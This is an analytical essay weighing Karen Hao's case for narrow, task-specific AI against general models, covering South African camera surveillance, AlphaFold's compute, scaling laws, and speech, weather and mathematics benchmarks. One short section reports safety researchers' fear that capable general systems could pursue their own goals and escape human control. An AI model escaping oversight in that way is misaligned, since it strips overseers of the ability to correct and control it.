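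The report calls this reliance on Chinese models a security risk. Many people in Washington fear something worse, that a country which stops scaling will leave the strongest systems to China. When Hendrix raised the argument, he recalled a warning at a House hearing that everyone would soon have an Einstein in their pocket, and that this Einstein might speak Chinese. Hao answered that Silicon Valley has played the China card "again and again and again", and that it has produced only more authoritarianism. American companies escaped sensible regulation and became authoritarian themselves, she said, so the world now has no example of technology built on democratic values. (Te Hiku would seem to be one.)

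In her answer, Hao shows that companies can abuse the argument, but she doesn't say what would happen if American companies stopped scaling and Chinese ones continued. Her advice that other countries stay out of the race is easier to defend, since most of them could not win it. For the United States, the objection stands unless narrow systems can match general ones in areas such as cyber defense, or the U.S. and Chinese governments agree to limits.

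### Surveillance in South Africa

Hao's own reporting shows that narrow systems can concentrate power too. In a passage that Daily Maverick (2025) quotes, she writes that facial recognition companies from all over the world competed for a foothold in South Africa to collect "valuable face data" after critics had attacked their products for failing on darker skin. She and Heidi Swart investigated the country's camera networks for the Pulitzer Center's *South Africa’s Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022).

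The company Vumacam had more than 6,600 cameras, most of them in Johannesburg, and rented the feeds mainly to private security companies. Its platform reads license plates and checks them against lists of wanted cars. Subscribers can add any plate to a private list without outside vetting, so guards could stop a car for no good reason. The platform also runs a program that the company iSentry first developed for the Australian military. The program trains on 100 hours of footage to learn what is normal in front of a camera, then flags anything else. Alerts in the control room flagged a man running and a woman standing in a hall texting.

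Vumacam says it does not use facial recognition, which it considers too unreliable. Another company, NEC XON, used it in 2016 to compare student protesters' faces with university ID photographs. NEC XON says it wanted to learn whether the protesters were students and to prevent property damage. Crime is a serious problem in Johannesburg, and some residents were eager for cameras. Vumacam credits the cameras with 85 arrests in one district in seven months, though it does not know how many led to convictions. But the people who can pay for surveillance are mostly white, while those watched without a say in it are mostly Black. Michael Kwet, who studies the industry, compares the cameras to the passbooks that Black South Africans had to carry under apartheid.

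Such systems have spread beyond South Africa. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including license plate readers and facial recognition.

The iSentry program easily meets Hao's technical criteria. It has one defined task and learns from about a third as many hours of recordings as Te Hiku's first speech recognizer. Vumacam is also a local company, so it would meet the standard in the title of her interview with Mahale (2026), *The only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local*. Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold, the narrow system she praises most often. The company made AlphaFold's protein predictions free to use, but the system's narrow purpose did not require it to do so.

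Hao's argument about power therefore depends mostly on governance. Scope still matters, since a radio station could build a speech recognizer but not ChatGPT. But a security company can afford a cheap model too, and people walking past Vumacam's cameras in Johannesburg could not refuse to take part as Te Hiku's speakers could. Hao wants everyone who will have a model used on them to have a say, which is a good answer to Vumacam, but that demand applies equally well to large general-purpose models.

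### Safety researchers and tool AI

Some AI safety researchers also favor narrow systems, but for a different reason. They fear that a capable enough general system could pursue goals of its own and escape human control. They would rather build "tool AI", which does bounded jobs under human direction. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He proposes legal caps on the computation used to train and run models.

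Hao says she does not expect AI to develop agency of its own. She argues that fear of rogue AI mostly helps AI companies, because it lets them claim that only they can safely control the technology.

Hao and Aguirre would presumably both welcome a program that predicts a building's electricity use. But Aguirre's criterion gives no reason to object to Vumacam's plate readers, which are narrow, or to badly paid annotation. Hao's concern with consent gives little reason to object to a general model that a public consortium built openly, even if someone later ran it as an autonomous agent. A cap on computation would restrict the largest models regardless of who owned them, while a rule about consent could restrict surveillance software of any size. If the safety researchers are right, Hao has another reason to oppose the race to AGI, but to use it she would have to stop treating AGI as mainly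 a myth.

### Pressure from below

Hao used to say that the solution was federal regulation. By May 2025 she had decided that Washington was on the companies' side, and she told Hendrix that change would have to start from the bottom. She lists what AI companies need, such as data, labor, land, energy and water, and asks who could withhold it. Artists sue, or alter their pictures so that models learn badly from them, and Hollywood's writers went on strike. She still asks governments for measures including privacy rules, stronger copyright protection and minimum wages for data workers. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* calls her roadmap "a little rudimentary" but a good start.

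In May 2026 Hao and several research groups launched the AI Resist List, a database of campaigns sorted by what they put pressure on. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes a Japanese union that asked a labor commission to make IBM disclose the AI data behind its pay decisions. The case was settled in the union's favor. In Quilicura, on the outskirts of Santiago, residents spent 12 hours answering 25,000 prompts themselves through a website that looked like a chatbot, to make people think about what it takes to produce a quick answer. The project mostly gained attention rather than concessions from a company.

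The AI Resist List's stated target is large generative systems. But Ruth and Meyers (2026), who both worked on the list, mention in *Tech Futures* an entry for O Panóptico, a Brazilian project that monitors facial recognition in public security. So Hao's collaborators also worry about narrow systems when the wrong people control them. Molnar, whose lab supports the project, admits that resistance does not always succeed. The compilers chose examples to give hope, so the list can't show how often such campaigns work.

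Ballot measures are a better test because they record defeats as well as victories. On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, by CNBC's count. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. These results are strong evidence that opposition reaches well beyond activists, as Hao claimed that spring in Democracy Now!'s *AI Resist List*.

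The local votes against data centers are much weaker evidence of support for task-specific AI. Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Nobody voted on what kind of models the data centers would run. Measures like these also tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, and a company that loses in one town can try another. Hao says protests stalled $100 billion of projects in 2025, but stalled projects can start again, and OpenAI and its partners have announced $500 billion for a single program, Stargate.

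## Whether task-specific models can deliver the benefits

Opposing a data center is easier if small models could do the same work, and Hao's main evidence that they could is AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA. Kohli (2026) of Google DeepMind writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that finding the shape of one protein in a laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

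AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and looks up similar sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. The system predicts a position for every atom except hydrogen, with a confidence score for each amino acid. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have solved. It then predicted about 350,000 more, and the team trained the final model on a mixture of solved and predicted structures.

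The usual score is the root-mean-square deviation. The scorer lays the predicted structure over the measured one and calculates

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^{\,2}},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom $i$. In a contest called CASP, teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers. In 2020, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, achieved a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, leaving out the worst-fitting 5 percent of atoms. The next best team's was 2.8. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

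AlphaFold, a model built for one task, has clearly delivered a large benefit. Kohli reports that more than three million scientists have used its free database, which covers over 200 million proteins. AlphaFold's creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

### Did AlphaFold need a supercomputer?

Hao said at MIT that AlphaFold has "no need for fast supercomputing" because the model and its datasets are small. The paper gives enough detail to check this. Training used 128 processor cores for about 11 days, or 950,400 seconds. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists two cores per chip and a top speed of 123 trillion operations a second, so the team had 64 chips. Real training runs reach only 30 to 50 percent of top speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI computing. At 40 percent,

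$$64 \times (1.23 \times 10^{14}) \times 950{,}400 \times 0.4 \approx 3 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations.}$$

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ floating-point operations, roughly 170,000 times as many as one AlphaFold 2 model. Jumper's team trained five versions of AlphaFold 2, plus an earlier model to predict the extra structures. Even if each of the six took as many operations as the first, Grok 4 took nearly 28,000 times as many as all of them combined.

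Hao is therefore right about the computing. At their average power, the 64 chips would use about 3.7 megawatt-hours in 11 days, not counting cooling and other equipment. That is around a third of what an American home uses in a year. The work requires far more computing than a laptop can provide, but many universities could afford it.

She is less right about the data. One database that AlphaFold searches for related protein sequences holds 2.2 billion of them. The Protein Data Bank is small in bytes, but laboratories around the world took decades to build it. It covered about 100,000 different proteins when the AlphaFold paper came out. At only $100,000 per protein, solving their structures would have cost $10 billion. AlphaFold was cheap to train because other people had already paid to produce this data.

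### What made protein folding suitable

Kohli thinks protein folding suited AI because it had a huge number of possible answers to search, a measurable goal and plenty of data. The goal and the data matter most for Hao's proposal, along with a problem that can be stated precisely.

AlphaFold's accuracy depends heavily on data. Jumper and colleagues found that it falls substantially when the system has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. Good design also mattered. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the contest in 2018 but was too inaccurate to be useful to scientists. The team then rebuilt it around facts about geometry and evolution, such as the fact that the distances between any three amino acids must be able to form a triangle.

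A clear test of a model's predictions can be harder to find than training data. DeepMind's materials model, GNoME, generated 2.2 million new crystal structures and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. Laboratories still have to make the promising ones and measure their properties, which is far slower than comparing a prediction with a known structure.

Te Hiku's transcription and the prediction of a building's electricity use both meet the conditions, but much of what people ask a chatbot to do does not. For example, a tenant may need help answering a landlord's letter, but nobody has a dataset of 100,000 such letters with the best reply to each, or an agreed way to score a reply.

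### The argument for scale

Scaling proponents often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argues that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, and these programs keep losing to general methods that use more computing power. Chess programs won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and speech recognition improved when statistical methods replaced hand-written rules about words and sounds.

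Sutton's essay supports Hao's opponents less than they tend to assume. He writes about general *methods*, and several of his examples are task-specific machines, such as a chess computer that wins by brute force. AlphaFold 2 is also at least a partial exception to his argument, since it owed much of its success to built-in knowledge of proteins.

Scaling laws make the case for bigger models more exact. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted the formula

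$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$L$ is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, $N$ is its number of parameters, and $D$ is the amount of training text. $E$ is the error that would remain however large the model became. $A$ and $B$ are constants, and the exponents are about 0.34 for $N$ and 0.28 for $D$. Doubling the parameters therefore shrinks the second term by about 21 percent, and doubling the text shrinks the third by about 18 percent. Each doubling costs more than the last and reduces the error by less, but a company can estimate the reduction before paying for it.

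A scaling law predicts how well a model guesses text, not how useful the model is. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Narrow models also improve with more data, so a scaling law alone is no reason to prefer a general one.

The better reason is that skills carry over from one task to another. Brodsky observes in his article on Hao that large models tend to pick up complex reasoning and programming without training for each task. A chatbot can help the tenant because it has learned about letters, housing law and polite refusals from text that nobody collected for this purpose.

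In *Building an AI Polymath*, the astrophysicist Shirley Ho (2026) proposes something similar for science, a single model that learns from telescopes, medical scanners, simulations and many other sources. She praises AlphaFold but complains that specialized models isolate each field from the others. To test the idea, researchers can train a model on one field, fine-tune it on a second, and compare it with a model trained only on the second field with the same amount of computing. In small and some medium-sized tests, models first trained on ocean currents or biological fluids did better on problems in aerodynamics and astrophysics.

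Ho runs a research group that builds such models, so she has a stake in the answer. She admits that nobody has a good measure of how much knowledge transfers between fields. She thinks today's leading language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world, so she is not asking for a bigger ChatGPT.

Results so far vary by field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a general physics model that did up to 29 times better than specialized ones and could handle physics problems missing from its training data. But in genomics, a model with 200 million parameters beat one with 40 billion. Breadth probably helps most when the same laws apply everywhere, as they do for moving fluids. The physics model is still narrow compared with a chatbot, so Hao might welcome it.

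Biologists use both language models and task-specific tools. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledged help from language models, almost as many as acknowledged specialized tools like AlphaFold. Benchling's *2026 Biotech AI Report* (2026) surveyed 100 biotech organizations that use AI and found that 76 percent used it to review literature and 71 percent to predict protein structures. Scientists benefit from both kinds of tool, and AlphaFold can't replace a language model for reviewing literature.

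### Comparisons in speech, finance and weather

A natural rival to Te Hiku's speech recognizer is Whisper, a general speech model that OpenAI released in 2022. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) note in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* that it was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell quotes the team's figure of 1,381 hours for te reo Māori, over three times what Te Hiku's first model had. The team objects that OpenAI took this audio without consent. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024) report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that Te Hiku's current design has 120 million parameters, compared with 1,550 million for the largest Whisper model.

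The available error rates come from different tests. FLEURS, a public test in about 100 languages, uses recordings of people reading translated sentences from Wikipedia. Te Hiku uses its own recordings.

| System | Test | Word error rate in Māori |
|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku | Its own | About 8 percent |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v1 | FLEURS | 15.6 percent |
| Small Whisper, fine-tuned on Māori | FLEURS | 30.5 percent |
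| Whisper Large v3 | FLEURS | 36.5 percent |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | FLEURS | 42.3 percent |

Te Hiku's figure is derived from the 92 percent accuracy that Lee reports, though Leoni and colleagues put the error rate at 10 percent. The fine-tuned result comes from the model's page, *Whisper Small Maori*. The three results below Te Hiku's without Māori fine-tuning come from ElevenLabs, which sells Scribe. Duncan and colleagues argue that FLEURS is a poor test of Māori. It seems to have only four Māori speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation, and the translations contain beginners' mistakes. A good recognizer could lose points for accurately transcribing what the speaker said.

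So the table can't show that Te Hiku beats Scribe. The FLEURS results can be compared with each other, and they support both sides. A small model with extra Māori training beat a much larger one, as Hao would expect. But Scribe, which handles many languages, made about half as many errors as the fine-tuned model. All these competing models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer general models may well do better.

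Averages can also hide failures in smaller languages. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested Whisper on interviews in English, Cantonese, Taishanese and te reo Māori. The best version got 12.1 percent of words wrong overall, which the researchers think is good enough for a first draft. Some versions were bad at detecting when a speaker had switched from English to another language, and even worse at transcribing what they said.

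In finance, a general model more clearly outperformed a specialist one. In 2023, the data company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, and drew about half its training text from financial documents. That year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's general model GPT-4 on questions about company reports that required several steps of arithmetic. GPT-4 got about 76 percent right and BloombergGPT 43 percent. BloombergGPT's financial training did not make up for its weaker reasoning. However, BloombergGPT was not a small model, and both models are now old.

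Task-specific models have done very well in weather forecasting compared with the traditional method, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, with only 37 million parameters, beat the leading European simulation on 90 percent of 1,380 measures, such as temperature and wind at different heights. The European forecasting center now runs AI models in its daily work. Stanford HAI reports that a newer model, FourCastNet 3, can produce a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes. Weather forecasting doesn't require a chatbot, but Microsoft's Aurora (2025) suggests that some breadth helps. Its developers trained it on many kinds of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks.

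### Mathematics

Mathematics seems ideal for a task-specific model, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested a specialized system called AlphaProof on the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. People first translated each problem into Lean, a programming language for proofs. AlphaProof then searched for a proof one step at a time, while Lean rejected any step that did not follow. It solved three problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, a specialized geometry system, solved a fourth. Together they reached the silver medal standard, but some problems took up to three days.

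A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard. They read the problems in ordinary language, wrote their proofs in English, and kept to the students' time limit of nine hours over two sessions. Google had given its model extra training in mathematics, so generality alone does not explain its result, but neither model needed the problems translated or a separate program for geometry.

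By November 2026, general-purpose models were doing original research. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to connect all the points in a network using links with the smallest total length. Computer scientists had spent decades looking for a method that uses no randomness and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The AI was OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers checked, simplified and explained what it produced.

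Open problems are the hardest case for Hao because they have no dataset of correct solutions, and a new idea may come from a distant part of the field. Her best reply is probably that somebody could build a small model for mathematics alone, since proof checkers provide a clear test. That may work, but specialized models were ahead in 2024 and general models overtook them within a year. She could also say that most people would rather have a cure for a disease than a faster algorithm. That is true, but a problem that interests only specialists can later matter to medicine, as protein structures did.

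### What DeepSeek's low cost shows

Hao also answers scaling proponents by arguing that better methods can replace brute force. In the interview *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, she says developers could have improved their algorithms to need less data and computing, but OpenAI chose speed. Her example, DeepSeek, supports this point. The company's technical report on its V3 model estimates a training cost of $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

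According to the same report, this figure covers only the official training run. It leaves out the cost of earlier research, failed experiments, staff, and answering users' questions afterward. The full cost of creating the model was certainly higher, perhaps many times higher.

V3 was also large by AlphaFold's standards. A common rule, which Epoch AI's guide explains, multiplies the parameters in use by the amount of training text and then by six. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each piece of text and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces:

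$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

That is about 150 times less than Grok 4, but 1,100 times more than one AlphaFold run. Cheap general models like V3 may weaken the case for narrow ones, because building a separate model for each job then saves less money. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of language model performance has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level.

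### Small models that need large ones

Many small models get their abilities from large ones. In *distillation*, developers have a large model answer many questions and train a small model to imitate the answers. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with R1, a reasoning model it had built on V3. It trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1.

DeepSeek also trained a model with 32 billion parameters through trial and error on practice problems, without using its larger model, R1. This model scored 47 percent on a difficult American mathematics contest. A model of the same size that had learned from R1 scored 73 percent, a gain that depended on the larger model already existing.

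A distilled model, like the clinic's fine-tuned one, depends on an earlier large training run, which complicates Hao's claim that scale is unnecessary. She could reply that the large models already exist, so the world could stop scaling and make good use of them. That would preserve most of today's benefits but give up whatever the next models might add. Had scaling stopped in 2024, the losses would have included the spanning tree algorithm.

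Other designs use a general model as a coordinator. A chemist describes a goal in plain language, and the model plans the work and calls specialized programs to do the calculations. Stanford HAI lists one such system with 137 chemistry tools and another, ChemAgents, that runs a robotic laboratory. Specialized tools remain essential in these designs because they calculate numbers that the language model would otherwise have to guess.

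The coordinator can be smaller than the largest models available. ChemAgents uses Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on about 15 trillion pieces of text. By the rule of six, that took about 80 times less computing than Grok 4. Hao could fairly argue that many useful systems need a general model of this size and no larger. But it is still a general model, and few laboratories could train one themselves. Companies also control access to the more powerful coordinators. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some have policies that slow public access to language-model agents that use biological AI tools. A biologist can download and run AlphaFold without asking anyone, but may have to wait for a company's permission to use an agent that runs it for her.
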